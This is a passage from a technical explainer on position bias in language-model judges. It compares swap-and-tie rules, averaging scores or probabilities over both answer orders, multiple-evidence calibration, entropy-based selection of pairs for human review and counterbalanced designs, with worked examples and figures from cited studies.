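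The tie rule also affected the conclusion about temperature. Lowering the temperature changed accuracy by an estimated −1.9 points when ties earned nothing, and by +8.0 points when a coin toss settled each two-to-two split. Neither estimate is distinguishable from zero at the study's level of confidence, but the difference between them is. Someone comparing two judges, or two settings of one judge, could pick a different winner just by changing the tie rule.

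The third premise fails when the judge is too weak to detect the difference, as can happen on JudgeBench, where no pair is a true tie. A stronger judge might choose correctly in both orders.

Premise 3 is more reasonable for pairs like those in Zheng and colleagues' position-bias test, where both answers came from the same model and even people sometimes couldn't tell them apart. So inferring equality from inconsistency works best when there is already good reason to believe the answers are close.

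### Three meanings of a tie

Zhao and colleagues separate harmless ties from harmful ones, a useful distinction for any method that produces ties. They studied prompts that tell a judge to ignore citations, not answer swapping, so their tie rates don't measure how often the swap-and-tie rule goes wrong.

A tie is the correct verdict when the two answers are equivalent. For example, Zhao and colleagues' pairs differ only in how they display citations, so a judge asked to assess only the content should call a tie.

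A tie can also reflect a difference too small for people to settle. In one set of pairs, both answers reached the same conclusion from the same main evidence, but one was slightly more specific. Two annotators judged 100 of these pairs and agreed on the more specific answer in only one. A tie from the judge on such pairs reflects about as much uncertainty as people have, and forcing a choice would create a false impression of precision.

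A tie is a problem when people can see a real difference between the two answers, because it reduces the procedure's resolution, which is its ability to tell apart answers that differ in quality. In another set of 100 pairs, both answers were correct, but one left out a necessary step in the reasoning. Both annotators preferred the complete answer on 91 of those pairs.

In the threshold model with a bonus of 0.5, the swap-and-tie rule returns a tie when d is 0, when d is 0.1 and people would also hesitate, and when d is 0.4 and people would agree on the better answer. The rule records all three the same way, so the tie rate can't show how many ties are between answers that people would agree on how to rank. Finding out requires human labels, or pairs with known correct answers, for at least a sample of the ties.

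A test made up of obviously good and obviously bad answers can show a low error rate and still miss most of the loss, which falls on pairs with moderate quality gaps. Pairs with a large gap lie far outside the range of d that produces ties, so the rule barely affects them.

### Agreement with and without ties

The earlier agreement figures for GPT-4 on MT-Bench come from a larger comparison by Zheng and colleagues, which includes other judges and votes from Chatbot Arena. The judges date from 2023, so the results are out of date, but the tables, unusually, give the number of votes behind each percentage. The Chatbot Arena votes came from members of the public who compared two anonymous chatbots. The MT-Bench votes came from experts, mostly graduate students, and the rows below cover the first turn of each conversation.

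| Votes and judge | Agreement with people, ties counted | Votes | Agreement with people, ties excluded | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, GPT-4 | 64% | 3,066 | 87% | 1,944 |
| Arena, GPT-3.5 | 54% | 3,061 | 83% | 1,567 |
| Arena, Claude | 53% | 3,062 | 84% | 1,475 |
| MT-Bench, GPT-4 | 66% | 1,343 | 85% | 859 |
| MT-Bench, Claude | 54% | 1,341 | 85% | 648 |
| MT-Bench, another person | 63% | 721 | 81% | 479 |

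As before, a verdict that changed with the order counts as a tie.

With ties excluded, the three judges agreed with the Arena votes at similar rates, between 83% and 87%. But GPT-4 had a usable verdict on 1,944 votes and Claude on only 1,475. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 and Claude both agreed with people 85% of the time, but Claude had usable verdicts on about a quarter fewer votes.

The missing votes include flips, ties that the judge called in both orders, and votes where the person called a tie. The human ties can't explain the gap between judges, because all three judges saw almost the same votes. People and GPT-4 both picked a winner on 1,944 Arena votes, so people must have picked a winner on at least that many. Claude therefore failed to give a consistent winner on roughly 470 or more votes that people had decided.

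Multiplying the percentages by the number of votes gives approximate counts of each kind of verdict. On the Arena data, GPT-4 picked the opposite winner from the human voter about 250 times, GPT-3.5 about 270 times and Claude about 240 times. The judges differed mainly in how often they picked the same winner as the voter, which was about 1,690 times for GPT-4, 1,300 for GPT-3.5 and 1,240 for Claude. Claude called more ties than GPT-4, which left it with about 450 fewer agreements with voters but almost as many disagreements.

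Excluding ties also leaves an easier set of pairs. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people, without ties, rose from 70% for systems close in quality to nearly 100% for systems far apart. Since close pairs are more likely to become ties, a judge with a large order effect is scored on a larger share of easy pairs. Excluding ties can also raise the score when the disagreements come from noise alone, as with the judge that picks x 80% of the time. When x is the better answer, a single call is right 80% of the time, but after swapping and dropping ties, 94% of the remaining verdicts are right. The judge decides only 68% of pairs this way, and its judgement hasn't improved.

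Scoring each answer separately would avoid order effects, because neither answer comes first, but it can still produce ties. Zheng and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 on the Arena votes, treating equal scores as a tie. With ties excluded, the separate scores agreed with people on 85% of 1,761 votes, compared with 87% of 1,944 votes for pairwise judging in both orders. For GPT-4, the swap-and-tie rule therefore left fewer pairs undecided than separate scoring did.

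Large differences in tie rates between judges change both raw agreement and kappa, which makes the judges harder to compare. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, therefore reports how often each of its eight judges calls a tie. For a judge that uses the swap-and-tie rule, it would also help to report the ties it called in both orders separately from those the rule created.

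## Averaging scores or probabilities over both orders

The swap-and-tie rule ignores how strongly the judge prefers each answer. If the judge strongly prefers x in one order and barely prefers y in the other, the rule records a tie, just as it would if the two preferences were equally strong. Swap averaging takes the strength of these preferences into account by averaging each answer's scores, or its probabilities of winning, over both orders before deciding which answer is better.

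### The two standard forms

Wang and colleagues introduced the score version in 2023 under the name balanced position calibration (BPC). The judge scores both answers from 1 to 10 in each order, and the answer with the higher average wins:

- final score of x = (score of x in the first slot + score of x in the second slot) / 2

With k judgments per order, each answer has 2k scores to average. This improved agreement with people in their tests.

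Suppose the judge scores x at 9 and y at 6 when x comes first, then x at 7 and y at 8 when y comes first. The two verdicts contradict each other, so the swap-and-tie rule records a tie. BPC averages the scores to 8 for x and 7 for y, so x wins.

The second version uses probabilities. Before a language model writes "A" or "B", it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and some systems let the evaluator read these numbers. Let p₁ be the probability that the judge picks x when x comes first, and p₂ the probability when x comes second. Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment*, combine them as

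- averaged probability for x = (p₁ + p₂) / 2

They write that averaging over both orders "eliminates positional bias" but takes two calls per comparison, and they also propose a way to estimate the bias from single calls. The claim is true in the sense that the averaged probabilities for x and y always add up to 1 and two equally good answers each get one half. But the average can still depend on how strong the judge's order effect is.

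### What averaging removes

Log-odds make it easier to see what cancels. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). They are 0 when p is one half, positive when p is higher and negative when p is lower.

Let f(x, y) be the log-odds that the judge picks the first-shown answer when x comes first and y second. We can split f into two parts:

- order-dependent part: s = (f(x, y) + f(y, x)) / 2
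- answer-dependent part: a = (f(x, y) − f(y, x)) / 2

Swapping the answers leaves s unchanged and reverses the sign of a, so s is the slot bonus and a is the judge's preference for x over y.

When x comes first, its log-odds are a + s. When y comes first, the log-odds for y are s − a, so those for x are a − s. The mean of a + s and a − s is a, so the slot bonus has gone and the preference remains. (That preference may still include a liking for long answers or a familiar style.)

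Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove this result in *DIAL* for a model in which each judge has one fixed slot bonus. When a pair is judged in both orders, the algebra also holds if the bonus differs from pair to pair. Suppose a judge's log-odds of preferring the first answer are 1.2 times the first answer's quality minus 0.8 times the second's. If x has quality 3 and y has quality 2, the slot bonus is 1. If their qualities are 6 and 5, the bonus is 2.2. Averaging over both orders gives x an advantage of 1 in both cases.

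The same split works for BPC, if f is the first answer's score minus the second's, and for graded verdicts. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) converts five verdicts, from "A much better" to "B much better", into numbers from 2 to −2, and compares 500 answers with a fixed reference in both orders. For a DeepSeek judge, the average preference was 0.52 points towards the reference, and the slot effect was 0.33 points towards the second slot. The reference would therefore have led by 0.85 points if it had always come second, but by only 0.19 if always first.

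A ceiling on scores can distort the averages, though. Suppose x deserves 9 and y deserves 8, and the first answer gets a 2-point bonus. x would get 11 when it comes first, but the scale stops at 10. The averages are then 9.5 for x and 9 for y, which halves x's advantage. *The Format is the Filter* warns of similar distortion at the ends of its five-verdict scale. It also treats the steps between verdicts as equal, which they may not be.

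### Probabilities or log-odds

Averaging probabilities gives a different number from averaging log-odds. For example, in one pair x might have a true advantage of 0.5 and the first slot a bonus of 1, both in log-odds.

| | Log-odds for x | Probability that x wins |
|---|---|---|
| x in first slot | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 0.818 |
| x in second slot | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | 0.378 |
| Average of the probabilities | 0.395 | 0.598 |
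| Average of the log-odds | 0.5 | 0.622 |

Without a slot bonus, x would win 62.2% of the time. The log-odds average gives this figure, while the probability average is closer to one half. A probability can't go above 1, so the bonus raises x's chances less when x comes first than it lowers them when x comes second.

Both methods always pick the same winner for a single pair, because the average probability is above one half exactly when a is positive, however large the bonus is. But the shrinkage can change which of two pairs appears to have the larger advantage. An answer with an advantage of 0.45 and no slot bonus gets 0.611, which is higher than the 0.598 in the example, although its true advantage is smaller.

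Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, give a formula for the shrinkage in terms of D, the first slot's share of wins minus the second slot's when the two answers are equally good. After probability averaging, the judge's log-odds respond to small differences in quality 1 − D² times as strongly as they should. If the first of two equally good answers wins 90% of the time, D is 0.8 and the log-odds respond only 36% as strongly as they should.

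The loss varies greatly between judges. The formula, applied to the slot preferences that *BayesJudge* estimated for news summaries, implies that averaging probabilities would keep about 99% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's sensitivity, 73% of GPT-4o-mini's and 4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's.

Liu and colleagues also measured the loss on real judgments. Across 15 judges, swap averaging kept a median of 93% of the sensitivity found by a statistical model that includes position. It kept only 71% for gemma-3n-E4B and 54% for Llama-4-Scout. The median excludes three judges whose sensitivity was zero in at least one of the fits used to select the 15. One of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, picked the first answer in more than 99% of swapped comparisons. Averaging such verdicts gives nearly every pair a score of one half, which removes the bias but provides almost no information about quality.

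The shrinkage also complicates rankings of several systems. The Bradley–Terry model, which many leaderboards use, gives each system a score and treats the difference between two scores as the log-odds of a win. Cai and colleagues prove that when there is an order effect, averaged probabilities generally can't fit this model exactly. With a slot bonus of 1, suppose x is better than y by 1 and y is better than z by 1. The averaged probabilities imply an advantage of 0.80 for x over y and for y over z, but 1.67 for x over z, where the model requires their sum, 1.60. The error is small here, and Cai and colleagues note that the best Bradley–Terry fit need not be far wrong.

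Averaging log-odds has the opposite weakness, because tiny changes in probabilities near 0 or 1 can have large effects. Suppose x's probability is 0.99 in the first slot and 0.02 in the second. The log-odds average gives 0.59. If the first-slot probability rises to 0.999, the log-odds result jumps to 0.82, while the probability average barely moves, from 0.505 to 0.510. Rounding or slight noise could easily cause such a change. Log-odds are the better choice when the probabilities are reliable and not extreme. Neither average is very useful if the judge always gives the first slot a probability near 1.

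With only two answers, judging both orders covers every possible arrangement. For choices among many options, *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) uses log averaging, rotating the list so that each option appears once in every position. This removes a position bonus that simply adds to each option's log-odds. But reversing the original list still changed the final answer on 13.8% of items in one test set and 18.3% in another. Rotation doesn't give every option each set of neighbours, and the neighbours can also affect the choice.

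### A close pair and a clear pair

The table compares averaging with the swap-and-tie rule on the pair above and on a pair where x has an advantage of 3. The slot bonus is 1 for both pairs, and the judge itself never outputs a tie. The judge gives its more likely verdict at temperature 0 and picks at random according to its probabilities at temperature 1.

| | Close pair (advantage 0.5) | Clear pair (advantage 3) |
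|---|---|---|
| Probability for x in first slot | 0.818 | 0.982 |
| Probability for x in second slot | 0.378 | 0.881 |
| Average of the probabilities | 0.598 | 0.931 |
| Average of the log-odds | 0.622 | 0.953 |
| Swap-and-tie at temperature 0 | tie | x wins |
| Swap-and-tie at temperature 1 | x wins 31%, tie 58%, y wins 11% | x wins 86%, tie 13%, y wins 0.2% |

On the clear pair, all the methods favour x. On the close pair at temperature 0, averaging detects x's advantage but the swap-and-tie rule doesn't.

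At temperature 1, the difference disappears over a large test set. With half a point for a tie, x's expected score on the close pair is 0.31 + 0.58 / 2, or about 0.60, the same as the probability average. The two scores match for any p₁ and p₂ if the calls are independent. Probability averaging then mainly reduces noise, since it uses the probabilities directly instead of one random verdict from each.

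Averaging can produce a winner even when two answers are equally good. If the higher average always wins, an answer with a probability of 0.501 beats one with 0.499, though the difference may be noise. An evaluator can treat averages within a set margin of one half as ties, or report the averaged probability without naming a winner.

An average near one half is also ambiguous. The judge may have given x about 0.5 in both orders, or 0.95 in one and 0.05 in the other. *SCOPE* (2026) measures a judge's uncertainty from the averaged probability, so both cases get the maximum uncertainty. That makes sense when deciding which verdicts to trust, but an evaluator has to keep both original probabilities to tell an undecided judge from one that favors a position.

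### When the judge returns only a verdict

If a provider's API returns only text, the evaluator can't read the judge's probabilities. One verdict per order gives x an average of 1, ½ or 0. For a judge that never calls a tie, this is the swap-and-tie rule with half points. The evaluator can't average log-odds either, because the log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared two ways of combining a judge's results from both orders, using judges from 2024. Each judge wrote an explanation and then chose between "better", "equal" and "worse". One method took the most likely verdict in each order and then combined the two verdicts. The other averaged the probabilities over both orders and then took the most likely verdict. On RewardBench, where each prompt has one preferred and one rejected answer,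 averaging first raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%, but GPT-4o's only from 88.1% to 88.4%.

A tie earned half credit in these tests, so settling conflicting verdicts with a coin toss wouldn't have raised the expected score. Llama-3.1-8B's gain must therefore come from information in the strength of its preferences. GPT-4o gained little, probably because its verdicts conflicted much less often.

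Picking a winner after averaging made Llama-3.1-8B overconfident. Its mean squared error, which penalizes confident mistakes most, rose from 0.240 to 0.265. Keeping the averaged probability instead of converting it to a verdict gave an error of 0.222. The averaged probability is therefore more useful than the winner it implies, at least for a weak judge.

Asking the judge to reason first can make its probabilities much less informative, even when the API returns them, because the judge has usually argued for one answer by the time it gives its verdict. Suppose its reasoning favours x 70% of the time, and it is then 99% sure of its conclusion. A single call will give x a probability of 0.99 or 0.01, although x wins about 70% of the time over many calls. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that reasoning narrowed the spread of verdict probabilities in both judges. On RewardBench, the average standard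 deviation of GPT-4o's pairwise verdicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it.

Leaving out the reasoning isn't always better, though. With averaged probabilities and a choice of two verdicts, GPT-4o scored 90.5% without reasoning and 88.6% with it. Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.6% without reasoning and 74.2% with it, so reasoning improved the weaker judge's score more than the extra detail in its probabilities did.

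When a judge scores both answers in one reply, the second score it writes depends on the first. To get the full set of probabilities, the evaluator has to insert each possible first score and run the model again, which is practical with a model on one's own computer but expensive through an API. OpenAI's API also returned only the 20 most likely tokens in these experiments. That is enough for a choice between "A" and "B", but when GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 99 without reasoning, the returned scores covered only about 90% of the probability.

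An evaluator without access to the judge's probabilities can estimate them by repeating the call in each order and counting the verdicts. This works only if the verdicts vary between calls, and they mostly don't at temperature 0.

Where the verdicts do vary, measuring a small preference takes many calls. For the close pair above, x's expected average is 0.598, a lead of 0.098 over one half. With ten independent calls in each order, the standard error is also 0.098, so the estimate would favour the wrong answer roughly one time in six. Reducing the 95% margin of error to the size of x's lead takes about 40 calls in each order.

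Reading the probabilities directly can give a much steadier result from two calls. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested a model that returns probabilities, using political science tasks, and repeated 493 identical pairwise requests. The winner stayed the same in 98.6% of cases, and the probability moved by 0.012 on average. Noise that small would rarely reverse a lead like x's, though it could still decide between two nearly equal answers.

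## Multiple-evidence calibration and human review of uncertain cases

Multiple-evidence calibration (MEC), which Wang and colleagues proposed in the same 2023 paper as BPC, changes how the judge arrives at its scores, whereas swap averaging changes only how the evaluator combines them. In MEC, the judge writes an explanation before it gives scores. It does this several times, and the evaluator averages the scores. Wang and colleagues also sent the pairs with the most mixed verdicts to human annotators. Their experiment was small and its judges are long out of date, but newer studies have tested its main idea, that a judge should reason before giving a verdict.

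### Explaining first and sampling several times

The usual template in 2023 had the judge give two scores on the first line and an explanation below them. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend only on the text before it, so the explanation could justify the scores but not change them. Wang and colleagues reversed the order and had the judge write "evaluation evidence" first, then a score for each answer.

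The evaluator samples k replies to this prompt, at a temperature above 0 so that they differ, and averages each answer's k scores. The evaluator can use MEC with the answers in one order, or combine it with BPC and take k samples in each order.

Multiple-evidence calibration (MEC) makes two changes at once: the judge explains its reasoning before scoring, and its scores are averaged over several samples. Explaining first may change the judgment, for better or worse. Averaging more samples only reduces noise, so if the first answer gets an extra point in every sample, that point remains in the average.

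Suppose y is better than x by 0.5 points, the first slot has a bonus of 1 point, and each judgment adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the difference between the two scores. The table shows how often x wrongly wins.

| Judgments | x first | y first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 69% | 7% | 38% |
| Three in one order | 81% | 0.5% | 41% |
| Six in one order | 89% | 0.01% | 44% |
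| Three in each order | – | – | 11% |

Extra samples in one order make the judge wrong more often when x comes first, and the average error rate rises. They help when the quality gap is larger than the bonus for coming first. If y were better by 1.5 points, taking six judgments instead of one in a single randomly chosen order would cut the error rate from about 16% to 6%.

Yagubyan's repeated trials give some support for this. GPT-4o-mini's apparent preference for "A" persisted over 50 trials per question and is unlikely to be chance. With GPT-4.1-mini, "A" won the majority on 17 of the 29 questions, which could easily be. (The earlier doubt about what "A" stands for applies to both figures.)

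### The experiment of 2023

Wang and colleagues tested MEC on their 80 pairs of answers from ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B. Three of the paper's authors labeled the pairs, seeing the answers in random order, and their majority label served as the reference. For methods that use only one order, the researchers chose the order at random and averaged the results of 100 runs. Accuracy here means agreement with the human majority label, with ties included.

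| Method | GPT-4 accuracy | GPT-4 kappa | GPT-4 cost | ChatGPT accuracy | ChatGPT kappa | ChatGPT cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores first | 52.7% | 0.24 | $2.00 | 44.4% | 0.06 | $0.10 |
| Explanation first, one judgment | 56.5% | 0.29 | $2.00 | 52.6% | 0.23 | $0.10 |
| Three judgments, one order | 58.7% | 0.30 | $3.19 | 53.2% | 0.24 | $0.17 |
| Six judgments, one order | 60.9% | 0.33 | $4.98 | 55.6% | 0.27 | $0.28 |
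| Three judgments in each order | 62.5% | 0.37 | $6.38 | 58.8% | 0.31 | $0.34 |
| The same, with people labelling 20% of pairs | 73.8% | 0.56 | $23.10 | 71.3% | 0.52 | $18.30 |

Asking for an explanation before the score cost nothing extra and gave ChatGPT its largest gain without human help, 8.2 points. GPT-4 gained 3.8 points, or about three questions. The further gain from three judgments isn't purely an effect of sampling, because Wang and colleagues used temperature 0 for single judgments and temperature 1 for repeated ones.

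The most useful comparison for order effects is between six judgments in one order and three in each order, because the number of judgments is the same. GPT-4 scored 60.9% with the first design and 62.5% with the second. The difference of 1.6 points is about one of the 80 questions, and the standard error of each score is about 5 points. Both designs used the same questions, so the comparison is more precise than the standard error suggests, but no test could establish a difference from a net gain of one question. ChatGPT also scored higher with the second design, by 3.2 points, or two to three questions.

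Wang and colleagues treat this comparison as evidence that BPC makes the judges fair. The results fit that claim but are much too weak to establish it. The case for judging both orders rests on the algebra of swap averaging and on the large changes in win rate that Wang and colleagues saw after swapping the answers.

The two designs probably didn't cost the same either. Wang and colleagues' preprint gives $6.38 for both, but the published version lowers the figure for six judgments in one order to $4.98. The published costs fit a simple pattern, in which GPT-4 charged about $1.405 to read the 80 prompts and $0.595 for each set of 80 replies:

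- six judgments in one order = 1.405 + 6 × 0.595 = $4.98
- three judgments in each order = 2 × 1.405 + 6 × 0.595 = $6.38

Judging in both orders means paying for the prompts twice. For $6.38, an evaluator could have had eight judgments in one order instead of six across both. The two extra judgments would probably have made little difference. When Wang and colleagues tried one, three, five and seven samples with ChatGPT, accuracy rose at first and then levelled off or fell slightly.

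They also varied the temperature, and accuracy was lower at both 0.2 and 1.4 than at settings such as 0.6 and 1.0. They attribute this to samples that are too alike for averaging to help at low temperatures, and to worse replies at high ones. They ran these tests on the same 80 questions, so the best settings may not carry over to other judges or tasks.

### Whether reasoning first reduces order effects

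With ChatGPT as judge, MEC lowered the flip rate from 82.5% to 35.0%. That is 38 fewer flips in 80 pairs, far more than chance could explain. When the judge named a winner directly instead of giving scores, the flip rate fell only from 50.0% to 42.5%, or six fewer flips. These figures combine the effects of explaining first and of sampling, and the study did not measure how many of the remaining flips were noise.

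In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model with a "thinking" mode that makes it write out its reasoning before it answers. They used the same prompt with the mode on and off. The table gives flip rates on a sample of 1,000 RewardBench items, calculated from the published consistency figures.

| RewardBench category | Thinking off | Thinking on |
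|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Chat Hard | 27.2% | 20.0% |
| Safety | 11.1% | 6.6% |
| Reasoning | 23.6% | 3.6% |
| Average | 16.6% | 8.7% |

Thinking halved the average flip rate, mostly because of the Reasoning category, where the judge's accuracy also rose from 77% to 96%. As on JudgeBench, the judge may have flipped less because it could work out the correct answer. If so, thinking reduced flips without reducing the slot bonus. Jayarao and colleagues did not measure disagreement between repeated calls, so some of the improvement could also come from reduced noise.

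The same study separates the effects of MEC's two parts better than the 2023 experiment did. Combining several judgments without thinking raised Qwen 3 4B's average accuracy by 0.9 points and took three times the computation of a single judgment. Thinking raised accuracy by 10.5 points and took 1.8 times the computation.

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models still had order effects. It compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, from the same family, which does not reason at length before answering. The table shows each judge's accuracy when the better answer came second minus its accuracy when the better answer came first, in percentage points.

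| Preference dataset | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Emerton-DPO | 54 | 25 |
| Orca-DPO | 32 | 11 |
| Py-DPO | 32 | 3 |
| Truthy-DPO | 20 | 5 |

The paper concludes that reasoning models consistently favour the later answer. DeepSeek-R1 did favour it on all four datasets, but DeepSeek-V3 favoured it much more strongly, so reasoning can't be the main cause. If anything, the comparison suggests that reasoning reduces this bias, though the two models also differ in their training.

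Reasoning can also change the direction of the bias. On Emerton-DPO, Llama 3.3 70B was 25 points more accurate when the better answer came first, while a version trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1 was 11 points more accurate when the better answer came second. An evaluator who turns reasoning on should measure the order effect again.

Wang, Lou and colleagues also told five models to reflect on their reasoning, check it for bias and correct any bias they found. On Truthy-DPO, average accuracy went from 70% to 69% when the better answer came first and from 74% to 78% when it came second. The gap between the two positions grew from 4 points to 9.

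*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* seems to suggest the opposite. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured how far a judge's averaged judgment moved, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they swapped the answers. When GPT-4o chose between two verdicts on RewardBench, the mean movement was 0.086 with reasoning and 0.087 without it. The mean squared movement, which gives extra weight to large changes, was 0.083 with reasoning and 0.037 without.

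Two sets of judgments can have the same mean movement under swapping but different mean squared movements. Suppose swapping moves a judge's probability for x by 1 on nine of 100 pairs and doesn't change it on the rest. The mean movement and the mean squared movement are then both 0.09. If swapping instead moves the probability by 0.3 on 30 of the 100 pairs, the mean is still 0.09, but the mean square is only 0.027.

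In this case, reasoning left GPT-4o almost fully confident in its verdicts, which turned mild shifts into nearly complete reversals but did not make it more sensitive to order on average. Without reasoning, the mean squared movement was lower for both GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B in every pairwise setting tested, but the mean movement was sometimes higher. On MT-Bench, for example, removing reasoning lowered GPT-4o's mean squared movement from 0.100 to 0.056 but raised its mean movement from 0.108 to 0.132.

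This is another reason to sample several times, since averaging many explanations can recover the strength of a preference that a single explanation does not show. Wang, Zhang and Choi used one explanation per order, so they did not test such averages.

Results without reasoning also depend on how the evaluator reads the verdict. A common shortcut is to compare the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the first token, even if the judge would have started with something else. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested this shortcut on small open models in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*. They found 924 pairs on which a Qwen3 judge would not have begun with a verdict in both orders. The shortcut gave a flip rate of 89.7% on these pairs, nearly always because it picked the first slot both times. When the judge wrote a reply before the researchers read its verdict, the flip rate was 47.5%.

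A judge choosing between two verdicts at random would flip 50% of the time, and accuracy on these pairs was close to chance with both methods. Writing a reply replaced a strong slot preference with near-random guessing. A study that compares this shortcut with written reasoning will exaggerate how much reasoning reduces order effects. The problem can't explain Wang, Zhang and Choi's result, though, because it would make judges without reasoning look worse, not better.

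The newest judges look even better when they explain first. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five 2026 language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which wrote a short explanation and then a verdict. They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. The researchers swapped the answers in 439 pairs and measured the share of verdicts that changed. They then subtracted the share that changed when they repeated the original prompt, so noise can't account for the result. Order affected the verdicts of all eight typed decision models but hardly affected those of the five language models.

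Two of the typed decision models build on Qwen3.8-27B, which was also one of the five language models, so a weaker base model doesn't explain their order effect. But their makers had fine-tuned them to return probabilities, which could have introduced the effect. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if the same judge stopped explaining its judgments.

Reasoning judges still show order effects on harder tasks. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between an original machine-learning research proposal and a version with a planted flaw. Models often chose correctly in one order but not the other. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible order effects, although on MT-Bench, swapping the order had changed its verdicts no more often than noise alone would.

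For cases where a model was right in only one order, the study then had Claude Opus 4.7 check the model's explanation for the correct choice. Claude Opus 4.6's explanation identified the planted flaw in 92.0% of these cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5's did in 75.7%. In many cases, therefore, the judge found a real flaw in one order but chose the flawed proposal in the other, so its correct choice was not a lucky guess.

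A bonus added to finished scores doesn't easily explain this. Order seems to affect the reasoning itself, and several models also wrote longer reasoning and reported less confidence when the original proposal came second. If the reasoning does depend on order, asking for an explanation first won't reliably remove order effects. The explanations could still help a person reviewing conflicting verdicts, since one explanation may point to a flaw the reviewer can check.

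### Choosing pairs for human review

Human review is most useful where the judge is likely to be wrong. Wang and colleagues looked for such pairs by measuring how mixed the judge's verdicts were. They called the measure balanced position diversity entropy. With k samples in each order, every pair has 2k verdicts. Let p(x), p(tie) and p(y) be the shares that favour x, call a tie and favour y, after translation from slots back into answers. Then

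- entropy = −[p(x) ln p(x) + p(tie) ln p(tie) + p(y) ln p(y)]

where a verdict that never occurs contributes 0. The entropy is 0 when all the verdicts agree and reaches its maximum, ln 3 or about 1.10, when the three verdicts are equally common.

Suppose k is 3. With x first, the judge picks x three times. With y first, it picks x once, y once and calls a tie once. The shares for x, y and tie are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6, so the entropy is 0.27 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.87. The table compares this pair with others.

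| Verdicts with x first | Verdicts with y first | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| x, x, x | x, x, x | 0 |
| x, x, x | x, x, y | 0.45 |
| x, x, x | y, y, y | 0.69 |
| x, x, y | x, y, y | 0.69 |
| x, x, x | tie, tie, tie | 0.69 |
| x, x, x | x, tie, y | 0.87 |
| x, tie, y | x, tie, y | 1.10 |

Entropy computed from only one order can miss position bias. A judge that always picks the answer shown first would give six identical verdicts in one order, for an entropy of 0. With three verdicts in each order, its verdicts would split evenly between the two answers, for an entropy of 0.69. In a test with ChatGPT as judge and six verdicts per pair, choosing pairs for human review by their entropy over both orders gave higher accuracy than using one order, which beat choosing at random.

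The score doesn't distinguish order effects from noise. A judge that always picks the first slot gets 0.69, and so does one whose verdicts are evenly split within each order. The score also doesn't reflect the direction of the disagreement. Three wins for x and three ties score as high as three wins for each answer, although x never loses in the first case. Comparing the verdicts between orders is a better way to find order effects specifically.

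Wang and colleagues replaced the judge's verdict with a human label on the 20% of pairs with the highest entropy (16 of 80). With GPT-4 as the judge, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 73.8%, slightly above the annotators' average of 71.7%.

Most of this gain was guaranteed. The human labels came from the majority of the three annotators, and the same majority label was the reference for measuring accuracy. All 16 replacements therefore counted as correct by definition. Replacing a random fifth of the verdicts would already have given an expected accuracy of

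- 0.8 × 62.5% + 0.2 × 100% = 70.0%

Choosing pairs by entropy added only 3.8 points, or three questions. For ChatGPT, choosing by entropy gave 71.3%, while random replacement would have given 67.0%.

GPT-4 had 50 correct verdicts before the human review and 59 after it, so nine of the 16 verdicts selected for review were wrong. A random selection would contain six wrong verdicts on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.7. Ten of ChatGPT's selected verdicts were wrong, compared with 6.6 expected by chance. The entropy score probably finds errors better than random selection, but the evidence from 80 questions is modest.

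The comparison with the average annotator is also uneven, because one annotator doesn't always match the majority. If a single annotator had reviewed GPT-4's 16 pairs and matched the majority 71.7% of the time, the final accuracy would have been about 68%. It could be even lower if people also tend to disagree on the pairs where the judge's verdicts vary.

At three minutes per pair and $7.50 an hour, one annotator costs $30 for all 80 pairs. Three annotators cost $18 for the 16 reviewed pairs, which leaves about $5.10 of the published $23.10 total for GPT-4's judgments. This is four fifths of the $6.38 that GPT-4 cost for all 80 pairs, so the total seems to leave out its judgments on the 16 reviewed pairs, although they are needed to compute the entropy score. Including them would bring the total to about $24.40. The 39% saving that the paper claims is based on ChatGPT's $18.30 total and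 the $30 for one annotator. Majority labels from three annotators on every pair would cost $90.

After the review, 21 of GPT-4's 64 remaining verdicts were still wrong. Low entropy shows only that the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, so reviewers never see a pair for which it consistently picks the worse answer.

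## Balanced designs and statistical estimates of the position effect

The swap-and-tie rule and swap averaging need two judge calls for every pair. An evaluator who only wants to know which system is better overall can often use one call per pair, as long as each system gets the favoured slot equally often. The evaluator can also estimate the slot bonus from the verdicts and subtract it.

### Random and counterbalanced slots

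In the simplest design, a script randomly decides which answer comes first in each pair. With exact counterbalancing, the script puts system x first on exactly half the questions and system y first on the rest. It should choose the half at random, because if x came first on all the writing questions and y on all the maths questions, a judge's preference for the first answer would make x look better at writing and y better at maths.

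Let w₁ be x's win rate when it comes first, w₂ its win rate when it comes second, and h the share of questions on which it comes first. The expected win rate is then

- h × w₁ + (1 − h) × w₂ = (w₁ + w₂) / 2 + (h − ½)(w₁ − w₂)

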